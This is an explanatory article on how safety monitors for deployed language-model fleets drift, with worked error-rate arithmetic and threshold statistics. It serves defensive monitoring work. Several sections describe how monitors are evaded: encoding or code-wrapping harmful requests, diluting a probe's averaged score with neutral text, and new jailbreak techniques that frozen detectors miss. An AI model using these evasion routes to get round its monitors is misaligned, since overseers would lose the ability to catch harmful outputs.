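# Monitor drift in deployed language-model fleets

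## What a safety monitor is and how it can drift

A safety monitor is a component that scores a language model's inputs or outputs and flags any whose score reaches a threshold. Companies run monitors because training alone does not make a model refuse every harmful request. After a flag, the system may block the reply, pass the conversation to a slower check or queue it for a human reviewer. Developers choose the threshold using data from before release, then assume that later inputs will resemble that data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) calls this a stationarity assumption. But users, attackers, policies and the language model itself all change, and the resulting change in the monitor's accuracy is called drift.

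### Text classifiers, activation probes and judge models

A text classifier reads only the prompt, the reply or both. Llama Guard, a language model that Meta fine-tuned for the job, is a well-known example. Developers train such a classifier on thousands of items that people have sorted into safe and unsafe. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the classifier never receives the written policy behind those labels. It has to infer the policy from the examples, so a new policy requires new examples and retraining.

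An activation probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that developers train on a language model's activations instead of on text. Activations are the long vectors of numbers that every layer produces for each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model processes a prompt. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, write the probe's score as s(x) = w·z(x) + b, where z(x) is the averaged and standardised activation vector for prompt x, and w and b come from training. The probe flags x when s(x) reaches the threshold T. The monitored model, called the backbone, computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their probes need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language model doing the same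 work, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. The drawback, as Duan (2026) points out in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, is that a probe fits the internal geometry of a single checkpoint (one saved version of the weights), while a text guardrail carries over easily from one model to another.

A judge model is a language model that receives the policy and the content together and writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. Operators can change the policy by editing its text, but running a judge takes time and computing power. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, timed several guards on four data-centre GPUs. Llama Guard 3 needed 0.83 seconds per item, while the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning judge, needed 8 seconds at its lowest reasoning setting and 63 at its highest, where it was also less accurate.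 A judge's threshold can also be hard to adjust. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one, so moving the threshold between them would change very few verdicts.

Production systems combine these designs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a text classifier. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the cases in between to a language model. This cascade is accurate and takes little compute, but the operator has to maintain two thresholds.

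### From one server to a fleet

A fleet is all the devices or installations that run copies of the same model and monitor. Its operator cannot see all the traffic or replace the model for everyone at once, which would be possible if the model ran on a server.

Monitors often run on the user's device to protect privacy. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *MobileGrail*, object that cloud-based guards for phone-operating agents send every screen to a remote server, including payments, messages and medical records. Their guard, built on a 2-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per weight, runs on a phone chip with a median delay of 4.7 seconds. *LiteLMGuard* (2025) describes another phone guard, also motivated by privacy, that works without a server. But an operator who never receives the prompts cannot check the monitor's decisions on them.

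A single device also cannot check itself. Someone who types 20 prompts a day, of which one in a thousand is harmful, produces a harmful prompt about once every 50 days, so a month of data from that phone is too little to tell whether detection has fallen. The evidence has to come from many devices with the same configuration, meaning the same backbone version, compression, monitor version, threshold, prompt template and retrieval corpus (the documents that the model can look up). A group of devices with the same configuration and similar use is called a cohort. Late updates increase the number of cohorts. A phone that is offline or short of storage may run last month's monitor on this month's backbone, and the resulting mixture of versions across a fleet is called version skew.

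### Error rates on a million devices

The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that a monitor flags. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items that it flags. A monitor's operating point is the pair of rates at its deployed threshold, and both are needed to judge its performance. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that Deepset v2, a prompt-injection detector, caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts, which makes it useless. ProtectAI's detector flagged only 4.2% of benign prompts but caught none of the requests in the "harmful" category.

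The base rate (the share of all items that are harmful) and precision (the share of flags that are correct) also matter to whoever reads the flags.

The running example is a fleet of 1,000,000 devices that each handle 20 prompts a day. Of these prompts, 0.1% are harmful, and the monitor has a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 70%. The fleet therefore handles 20,000,000 prompts a day, of which 20,000 are harmful and 19,980,000 are benign.

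| Daily outcome | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | 1% of 19,980,000 | 199,800 |
| True flags | 70% of 20,000 | 14,000 |
| Missed harmful prompts | 30% of 20,000 | 6,000 |
| Precision | 14,000 of 213,800 flags | about 6.5% |

The monitor wrongly flags only one benign prompt in a hundred, but benign prompts outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so roughly fourteen flags in fifteen are wrong.

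The 70% detection rate is realistic for a probe. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probes of Shire and Kim caught between 70% and 83% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, before any update, but only about 40% in another, Aegis 2.0. The 1% false-positive rate is high by production standards. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their finished system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, the example fleet would produce 10,000 flags a day, half the number of harmful prompts. But their system looks only for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are presumably far rarer than one in a thousand.

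### What can change

Machine learning researchers already have names for some causes of drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, distinguishes data drift (the inputs change), concept drift (the relation between an input and its correct answer changes) and label drift (the mix of classes changes). For a safety monitor, these correspond to changes in the inputs, the policy and the share of prompts that are harmful. A safety monitor can also drift when the activations that a probe reads change, or when the monitor's own weights change.

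Inputs change when attackers find new wordings, when users take up new topics or when an assistant starts to retrieve different documents. A monitor can perform worse on changed inputs even when no attacker is involved. For example, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones.

A change in the harmful share is easy to misread. If the share on the example fleet falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, true flags drop to 1,400 a day while false flags stay near 200,000, so precision falls from 6.5% to 0.7%. Reviewers would conclude that the monitor has broken, even though neither of its error rates has changed.

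A policy change can reverse the right answer to a prompt even if the prompt's wording stays the same. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of a healthcare startup that decides to allow general wellness explanations and refuse diagnostic prescriptions. A monitor trained to flag critical medical questions then produces false positives on wellness advice. Monitor developers also change what their monitors should flag. Shire and Kim left successive Llama Guard releases out of their main comparison because the list of hazards had changed as well as the model.

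Activations matter only to probes. When the backbone is replaced or compressed, the same prompt produces different activations, so the probe's score changes even though the policy hasn't. The monitor's own weights change when developers retrain it on new attacks or compress it to fit on a phone. An operator who rents a judge model may not know that it has changed, because providers update models under unchanged names (Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*).

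These causes lead to different failures. A stale detector is a monitor that separates harmful from benign items less well than it did at validation because something around it changed. Threshold drift is a change in the operating point even though the threshold's numerical value stays the same. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on new data.

| What changes | Monitors exposed | Possible failure |
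|---|---|---|
| Inputs | All | Stale detector, threshold drift |
| Harmful share | All | None of the three; precision changes |
| Policy | Text classifiers and probes; judges until someone edits the prompt | Stale detector, threshold drift |
| Activations | Probes | Stale detector, threshold drift |
| Monitor's own weights | All | Catastrophic forgetting after retraining, threshold drift |

### The same ranking with different flags

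Stale detectors and threshold drift often share a cause, but the usual quality metric, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), measures only the first because its calculation doesn't use a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random benign one, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. Duan counts a working probe as stale when an update lowers its AUROC by at least 0.05 or leaves it below 0.70.

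Five made-up scores show what that omission hides. The threshold is 6.

| Prompt | Original score | Every score + 2 | Every score − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign A | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Benign B | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Benign C | 5 | 7, flagged | 2 |
| Harmful D | 4 | 6, flagged | 1 |
| Harmful E | 8, flagged | 10, flagged | 5 |
| False-positive rate | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| True-positive rate | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
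| AUROC | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |

There are six pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt, and the harmful prompt scores higher in every pair except one, where D scores lower than C. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change which prompt in a pair scores higher, and neither does any other strictly increasing transformation, as a short proof in *proxymate* (2026) shows. But after the upward shift the monitor starts to flag a benign prompt, and after the downward shift it catches nothing. A monitor fails closed when it flags far more than intended and fails open when it flags far less. Shire and Kim set the cutoffs for these failures at a doubling and a halving of the false-positive rate. In their worst case, a public model update raised the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean about three million false flags a day on the example fleet.

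Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, ran a larger version of this exercise on constructed scores. A pure shift left AUROC unchanged but reduced accuracy at the fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550, close to chance. Varshney then weakened the signal relative to the noise, as in the stale-detector case, and AUROC changed by up to 0.13. The right response depends on which change has occurred, because a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal.

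A monitor's AUROC can fall while its detection rate at a particular threshold rises. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a different training objective lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the share of harmful cases it caught from 78% to 81% at a threshold meant to allow 10% false positives. This was an exploratory result, and a variant of the objective aimed at 5% false positives made detection much worse. Still, the 10% result shows that the monitor with the highest AUROC may not be the best one at the threshold in use.

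### When the watched model changes instead

If a fine-tuned backbone starts to comply with requests it used to refuse, a monitor on its replies should flag more of them, even if the monitor itself has not drifted. Kaplan uses the term "disposition drift" for a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as its readiness to refuse dangerous requests. A model can also change with little effect on a monitor's output. Varshney cites work by Kadadekar in which 4-bit compression cut refusals by 12 to 68 percentage points while probes barely registered the damage.

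Kaplan's own experiments show that a model's internal state can change without a matching change in its replies. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. In the model that reasons before answering, internal readings shifted steadily as that share rose, but the answers looked no worse than after training on correct advice until the harmful share passed three quarters. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers also shifted steadily. With reasoning on and the harmful share below three quarters, a monitor of the model's replies would correctly have raised no alarm.

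To separate the two kinds of drift, hold the content fixed. If a text classifier gives a stored set of prompts and replies the same scores as at release, a rise in live flags comes from the traffic or from the backbone's behaviour. A probe needs more care because its scores on stored prompts depend on the backbone. Stored labels help in this case. If the policy hasn't changed, a prompt that was benign last month is still benign, so a new flag on it is a monitor error.

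### Why the failure is silent

Leong observes that a monitor's accuracy can slip from 95% to 80% without producing an error message, as a crash would, so the drop goes unnoticed until someone supplies the correct labels. A periodic check may find the problem only after days or weeks. In a fleet with private prompts, the labels may never become available.

The monitor's own confidence is a poor substitute for checking its accuracy. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added artificial noise to the vectors that a toxicity classifier reads. AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance level, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors came with confidence above 0.8. The collapse is little evidence about real updates because the noise was so large. Under the paper's formula, it has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of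 896 coordinates, which adds up to a length of about 0.6 on vectors of length 1. The experiment does show that a linear classifier can be confidently wrong. Judge models can also fail silently. Leong found that when a tight length limit cuts off a reasoning model before it gives a verdict, software may read the empty reply as a default score.

Counting flags helps detect a rise in the false-positive rate but not a fall in the true-positive rate. If the false-positive rate on the example fleet doubles, daily flags rise from 213,800 to 413,600 and users complain. If the true-positive rate halves to 35% and nothing else changes, the monitor misses 13,000 harmful prompts a day instead of 6,000, but daily flags fall by only 3.3%.

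## Setting the threshold and recording the reference

An operator can recognise drift only by comparing the monitor's current behaviour with a record of its behaviour at release. The operator first makes this record by noting the exact configuration, collecting benign prompts that resemble the fleet's traffic, using them to set the threshold, and storing enough information to repeat the measurement later.

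### Fixing the configuration

A threshold is valid for only one configuration. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six small models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that held false alarms to 2% differed more than threefold between models, and one model lost 28 points of F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) when it used another model's threshold. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a study of phishing filters, recommends freezing the complete scorer before setting its threshold on fresh legitimate examples.

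Version numbers alone are an incomplete record. Of the 18 numbered model updates that Shire and Kim list, seven also changed settings in the model's configuration file, such as the maximum input length. Three changed the text wrapped around each user message, for example by adding a default system prompt. Activations depend on that text too, so changing it can change the score for the same prompt. For systems that answer from retrieved documents, *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) also includes the retriever, the document collection and the threshold rule in the configuration. The record for a probe also needs to include the layer the probe reads, how it averages activations and its standardisation constants.

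### Finding benign prompts like the fleet's

Only benign prompts are needed to set the threshold, because the false-positive rate depends on nothing else, but they have to resemble the traffic. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on the training part of one image-safety benchmark. The rate averaged 5.1% or 6.0% on the test part, depending on the scoring method, and 19.5% or 17.4% on a different benchmark. A mismatch affects some monitors less. When Bista and colleagues set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate on one collection of legitimate email and tested on another, a small fine-tuned classifier flagged 2.1% of the emails, while two general language models flagged under 1%.

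The sample should match the fleet's traffic in its proportion of long conversations as well as in topic, because the probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short inputs failed on long ones.

Operators should measure false positives separately on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, because adding many of these prompts to the threshold-setting sample would raise the threshold and lower detection across all traffic. XSTest, a public test of overcautious behaviour, has 250 such prompts. In one of Shire and Kim's models, a probe with its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate flagged 5.3% of them before any update. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) likewise found that a low rate of false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones.

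Where prompts stay on the device, the sample may have to come from volunteers or testers, who differ from ordinary users. Bista and colleagues warn that items confirmed as legitimate are often those that an earlier filter cleared, which also biases the sample. It then lacks the benign prompts that score highest, so the new threshold is too low. Leaving harmful prompts in the sample makes the threshold too high. At the example fleet's rate of 0.1%, an unchecked sample of 1,000 contains one harmful prompt on average, and that prompt will probably have one of the ten highest scores.

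### How far the true rate can lie from the target

Shire and Kim set the threshold T at the lowest score that at most 1% of the prompts in the benign sample reach. If no scores are tied, T is the tenth-highest score in a sample of 1,000 prompts and the fiftieth-highest in a sample of 5,000. A threshold picked by its rank in a sorted sample is called an order statistic.

Exactly 1% of the sample reaches T, by construction. The share of all future benign prompts that will reach it depends on which prompts happened to be in the sample. The uncertainty has an exact form, which statisticians have known since the 1940s. If scores are continuous, replacing each with its percentile among all benign scores turns the sample into n random points spread evenly between 0 and 1. These points leave n + 1 gaps of equal average size, and the share above the tenth-highest point is the sum of ten gaps. Its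 average is therefore 10/1,001, almost exactly 1%, and its distribution is

R ~ Beta(n + 1 − k, k).

Here R is the true false-positive rate, n is the number of benign prompts and k is the threshold's rank counted from the lowest score, so the tenth-highest of 1,000 has k = 991. Beta(a, b) is a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with mean a/(a + b). Dubey and Huo use it to state an upper bound:

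u = the (1 − γ) quantile of Beta(n + 1 − k, k).

The true rate exceeds u with probability γ, which the operator chooses in advance. Ties can only make the bound more conservative, provided the monitor flags scores strictly above the threshold. The bound also requires the sample prompts to be independent draws from the same traffic as later prompts. Twenty prompts from one user are less informative than one from each of twenty users.

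| | 1,000 benign prompts | 5,000 benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10th-highest score | 50th-highest score |
| Distribution of the true rate | Beta(10, 991) | Beta(50, 4,951) |
| Central 95% range | 0.48% to 1.70% | 0.74% to 1.29% |
| Upper bound u at γ = 5% | 1.56% | 1.24% |
| False flags a day on the example fleet (95% range) | 96,000 to 340,000 | 148,000 to 258,000 |

The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the threshold's rank from the top, or about 32% if the threshold is the tenth-highest score and 14% if it is the fiftieth-highest. A target of 0.1% therefore needs ten times as many prompts as a target of 1% for the same relative error.

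An operator who wants confidence that the true rate stays below the target must set the threshold higher. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets and set each threshold so that at most 5% of the benign sample exceeded it. Only about half of those thresholds kept the true rate under 5%. Their remedy is to choose the lowest rank k for which

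Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j) ≤ δ,

where α is the target rate, δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. For α = 1% and δ = 5%, this puts the threshold at the fifth-highest of 1,000 scores or the thirty-ninth-highest of 5,000. The average false-positive rate is then 0.5% or 0.78%, so the smaller sample costs more detection. With fewer than 299 benign prompts, even the highest score in the sample cannot give this assurance.

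An operator who ignores sampling error will see drift where there is none. Suppose the operator sets a threshold that flags 1% of 1,000 prompts, then later checks 1,000 new ones. Because both samples are noisy, the check will flag 2% or more about 3% of the time even if nothing has changed. Across 50 configurations, one or two would appear to have failed.

The remedy is to measure the false-positive rate at release on a second benign set, separate from the one used to choose the threshold, and to score those same prompts again at each check. Shire and Kim also compared rates on identical prompts, but they redrew the split between threshold-setting and test prompts 1,000 times. For one Llama 3 update, the false-positive rate rose by a factor of 2.4 on average, with a 95% range of 1.96 to 3.13 across the splits, so the update crossed their twofold cutoff for failure on some splits but not others.

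### Choosing the target rate

The right target for the false-positive rate depends on what happens after a flag. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, argue that guards often have to keep this rate below 1%, because blocking legitimate requests drives users away. The rate can be higher if a flag only triggers a second check. Bista and colleagues use several cutoffs on one score. The strictest, at 0.5%, allows automatic blocking, and a looser one, at 10%, sends an item to an analyst.

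On the example fleet, lowering the target false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would cut false flags from 199,800 to 19,980 a day. If detection fell from 70% to 50% as a result, missed harmful prompts would rise from 6,000 to 10,000 a day, but one in three flags would be correct instead of one in fifteen. The operator has to measure the loss of detection, because it can be large even when the AUROC is good. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found several detectors that separated attacks from benign prompts reasonably well overall but performed poorly at strict thresholds.

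### One threshold or several

Different configurations need different thresholds. Within one configuration, users with different needs can share a threshold or have their own, but a shared threshold can wrongly flag some groups much more often than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues later improved flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in a general-knowledge benchmark and 26.05% of those in a harder, specialist one. If 2% of the example fleet's devices belonged to chemists with a 26% false-positive rate, those devices would produce more than half of the false flags that a fleet-wide rate of 1% allows.

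Raising the threshold for chemists would give them fewer false alarms, but it would weaken detection among the people best placed to ask for dangerous chemistry, and among anyone else who managed to join that cohort. Each extra threshold also needs its own few thousand benign prompts, so 50 cohorts with 5,000 each would need 250,000 prompts.

Harmful examples can help operators decide where a local adjustment is safe. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) grouped safe inputs by their internal features and found that unsafe inputs fell mostly into a few of the groups. This let them adjust scores for each group using a small labelled set. Without such labels, a sensible default is one threshold per configuration, with false-positive rates reported separately for each cohort. A cohort gets its own threshold only when it has enough benign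 prompts to set one and enough harmful prompts to measure how much detection would be lost.

### Scores that leave no room to adjust

All of this assumes that scores vary enough for a threshold to move between them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, the July 2026 paper that introduced the ResponseGuard classifier, reports that the reasoning guard with 99.8% of its scores at zero or one kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-positive budget. This happens because a threshold cannot separate prompts with the same score. If 80 of 1,000 benign prompts score exactly one, the operator can flag all 80 or none, so no threshold gives a 1% false-positive rate.

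The paper covers one reasoning guard and one family of benchmarks, but Chegini and colleagues found the same pattern in text. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to classify content with or without reasoning first. At a 1% false-positive rate, its average recall on safety benchmarks was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it, although reasoning improved overall accuracy. As the model reasoned about one harmless input, the probability it assigned to "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. The model ended up as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its right ones, so a stricter threshold could not separate them. Averaging the scores from the two modes recovered much of the lost recall.

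Judges that state a score in words can have a similar problem. In tests by Bista and colleagues, GPT-4o, an older model, gave only ten distinct scores across almost 40,000 emails. One threshold flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and caught 56.4% of the bad ones. The next available threshold flagged 1.5% and caught 88.7%. Rescaling the scores cannot help because tied items stay tied. Averaging three randomised runs produced 105 distinct scores and caught 73.2% of the bad emails at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but took three times as much computation. Before release, an operator should therefore count the distinct scores near the intended threshold and reject a monitor that has no usable setting there.

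### What to store for later checks

The first stored set is the benign reference set, which contains the prompts used to set the threshold and the separate prompts used to test it. Each entry needs its score at release and the full input, including earlier turns and retrieved documents. After a model update, the operator must run the same inputs again to check or re-set the threshold. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples, but based on the Beta ranges above, 5,000 is a better number for a 1% target.

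The second is a labelled test set of harmful and benign items, with the harm category and policy version recorded for each. It has to be large enough within every category, because an average over all harmful items can hide the loss of one. For a monitor that catches 70% of a category, a 10-point fall means 60%. The number of stored items needed to notice it is approximately

N = [z₁√(b + c) + z₂√(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)².

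In this formula, b is the share of items that lose their flag after a change and c is the share that gain one, so b − c is the fall in detection. The constants z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. If 15% of items lose their flag and 5% gain one, N is about 120.

| How the operator checks for a fall from 70% to 60% | Harmful items per category |
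|---|---|
| Same stored items; 10% lose their flag, none gain one | about 60 |
| Same stored items; 15% lose their flag, 5% gain one | about 120 |
| As in the row above, for ten categories with a 5% false-alarm chance in total | about 230 |
| A fresh sample before and after the change | about 280 in each sample |

Shire and Kim, who also counted a category as lost after a 10-point fall, had between 47 and 99 labelled harmful prompts for each of three categories. By this calculation, 99 prompts are enough only if few items gain a flag while others lose theirs, and 47 are too few even if no items gain one. A fleet with ten harm categories should plan for about 2,300 harmful items. Repeated checks over many updates need a further allowance for false alarms, which is calculated in the section on scarce labels.

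## New attacks, changing users and refreshed documents

A monitor's error rates are averages over the text it receives, so new attacks, changing users and refreshed documents can change those rates even if the monitor, the threshold and the backbone stay the same.

### Ten months of dated attacks

Measuring how quickly a monitor becomes less accurate requires dated attacks, which most collections lack. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request that it would normally refuse. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month of data to detect jailbreaks, and did not update it afterward. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. If all 20,000 daily harmful prompts on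 the example fleet were jailbreaks like these, misses would rise from 40 a day to 1,100.

In the last month, the detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Moving the threshold to allow a 1% false-positive rate would have raised the share caught to 97.5%. On the example fleet, that change would catch 600 more harmful prompts a day but add about 180,000 false flags.

The dates are partly reconstructed. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten at random, favouring templates with many votes or fast-growing votes, and gave each draw its own harmful request. The other jailbreaks, about 900, come mainly from forums and carry real dates. Most of the drift in the dataset is therefore a change in which templates were popular. The harmful requests do not drift,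 because the researchers assigned them at random. A template also enters the data only on the day its votes peaked, so the dataset leaves out the period when an attack is new and few defenders know about it.

The attacks are also a fairly easy kind. They are single messages, written by people, that work with any harmful request, and the researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. When the researchers tried two kinds of machine-generated attack that the dataset lacks, even a detector that had regularly retrained itself caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew a harmful reply. Operators can expect misses to rise slowly while attackers keep reworking old templates, but a new technique can suddenly make the detector miss most attacks.

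Smaller monitors may become outdated faster as attacks change, which matters for monitors that run on phones. At a 1% false-positive rate, the frozen 3-billion-parameter detector caught 98.0% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while one about a third of its size caught 93.5%. Weekly retraining with correct labels raised these rates to 99.8% and 99.7%. So the smaller model could learn the later attacks but generalised to them less well from the first month's examples. These results come mostly from single training runs, and retraining also gave both models more data, so the differences are only a rough measure of how quickly each detector becomes outdated.

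Few newer tests use attacks with known dates. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2023 data as evidence that detectors perform worse under new attacks. Leong inserted real jailbreaks into a stream of text at a fixed point, but did not show that they were newer than the classifier's training data.

### Unfamiliar formats

An old attack can still be unfamiliar to a particular monitor. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) rewrote 100 harmful prompts from a public safety dataset in three ways each and gave all the versions to the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard.

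| Format of the same 100 requests | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Plain language | 72% |
| Wrapped in a template | 50% |
| Placed inside computer code | 20% |
| Encoded | 12% |

With 100 prompts per format, sampling error is at most about ten points either way, so the falls are real. Their meaning for safety is less clear, because Yang and colleagues did not check in this test whether a model could still understand and answer each recast prompt. A missed request does little harm if the backbone cannot decode it. They also recast no benign prompts, so a guard that flagged everything in an odd format would have scored 100%.

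*DecipherGuard* (2025) describes a larger test, which applied ten attack methods to 1,879 harmful prompts to produce 18,790 disguised prompts. The paper's own guard, designed to detect such prompts, caught 94.05% of them, a rate 36% to 65% higher than those of the existing guards tested.

### A guard in production in 2026

The most recent dated evidence comes from a guard that the security company Sangfor put into production on 30 March 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 new kinds of threat required updates to the guard between April and June. The researchers built test sets for six of them, mostly from live traffic. The original guard's F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) ranged from 21.6 to 84.1 on these sets and from 77.0 to 93.7 on six public benchmarks. Re-running only the public benchmarks would have revealed little of the problem.

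For two of the threats, they also give the error rates.

| Test set | Harmful items caught | Benign items flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 17.8% | 52.4 |
| Role-play framing | 97.4% | 66.9% | 84.1 |

The guard missed most of the gambling requests, which were new in content but ordinary in form. On role-play it made the opposite error, flagging two thirds of the harmless examples. The F1 score barely shows this error. The published figures imply that about two thirds of the role-play items were harmful, and a monitor that flagged every item in such a set would have an F1 of about 80.

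These results show that a monitor can have serious gaps within three months of release, and that a new format can make it fail closed as well as open. They do not give a general rate of decay, because Ming and colleagues chose threats that had already caused trouble.

### How users move benign scores

Plenty of people play roles or write fiction with a chatbot for harmless reasons. If more of them start to do so, the overall false-positive rate rises even though the monitor treats each kind of prompt exactly as before. The overall rate is a weighted average:

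f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here w₁ is the first kind of prompt's share of benign traffic, f₁ is the monitor's false-positive rate on it, and so on. Suppose role-play grows from almost nothing to 1% of the example fleet's benign prompts, and the monitor wrongly flags 66.9% of it, as Sangfor's guard did. The overall false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.66%, and false flags rise from 199,800 to about 331,000 a day. A person who uses the assistant only for role-play would have 13 of 20 daily prompts flagged, while the average user would get one false flag every three days. A monitor can therefore be unbearable for people who use the assistant in one particular way while the fleet's average looks tolerable, though the real effect could be smaller because Sangfor's examples may be harder than typical role-play.

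New topics work the same way, as the chemistry questions in the previous section showed. There is less evidence on new languages. Two American guards, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, performed poorly on test traffic that mixed Chinese and English, and Ming and colleagues attribute part of this to templates that centre on English. But one of their test categories was misinformation about territorial sovereignty, which the guards' developers may never have meant to flag, so differences in policy may also explain some of the poor performance. Sangfor's automated updates handled 14 of 15 threats and failed on an attack in a language with little training data. There seems to be no published test of how a monitor's scores on benign prompts change when its users switch languages. An operator who launches in a new country should therefore collect benign prompts there and measure the false-positive rate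 before relying on the old threshold.

Conversation length matters because of how monitors handle long text. Meta's PromptGuard, for example, reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so Piet and colleagues cut longer prompts into segments and kept the highest score. If a monitor wrongly flags one benign segment with probability f, and the segments are independent, it flags a benign text of m segments with probability

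1 − (1 − f)^m.

If each segment has a 1% chance of a false flag and segments are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a conversation is 4.9% with five segments and 9.6% with ten. Segments of one conversation resemble each other, so the real increase is probably smaller, but longer conversations will still produce more false flags at the same threshold.

A linear probe that averages activations over all tokens has the opposite weakness. Its score is the average of its tokens' individual scores. If a harmful passage scores 10 on its own, adding the same length of neutral text with a score of 0 reduces the average to 5, and a probe with a threshold of 6 then misses the harmful passage. This dilution is one plausible reason probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones in the tests by Kramár and colleagues.

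Judge models may also become less reliable in long conversations, because language models can lose track of them. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three older models 100-turn bookkeeping tasks, such as tracking the stock in several warehouses. With the whole conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, although the questions had not become harder. The replies stayed much more coherent than they were accurate. None of the models was judging safety, so the result is only a reason to test judges on long conversations before relying on them there.

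### A change confined to one group

Some changes affect too little text to show up in overall statistics. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on older comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments, and tested it on comments from 2017. They measured how much the text had changed by calculating the Jensen–Shannon distance between the old and new frequencies of short character sequences. With base-2 logarithms, this distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share nothing. The result was 0.0775, far below their alarm level of 0.30, even though the share of comments that attacked people for their identity had risen by 3.25 percentage points.

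The overall measure could hardly have reacted to a change of that size. Suppose that new text replaces a share p of the old and has no character sequences in common with it, which is the most visible change possible. The distance D then satisfies

D² = ½ log₂[1/(1 − p/2)] + ½ {(1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)] + p}.

For p = 3.25%, D is about 0.13. D reaches 0.30 only when p is about 17%, so an entirely new form of abuse could make up a tenth of all text without triggering the alarm.

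The alarm threshold was also very high. When Xin and colleagues moved a classifier from one dataset to another that contains deliberately difficult hate speech, it caught only 71% of the toxic items. The distance was 0.28, and the alarm again did not go off. A lower threshold would have caught that change, though it might also have set off alarms about harmless changes in topic.

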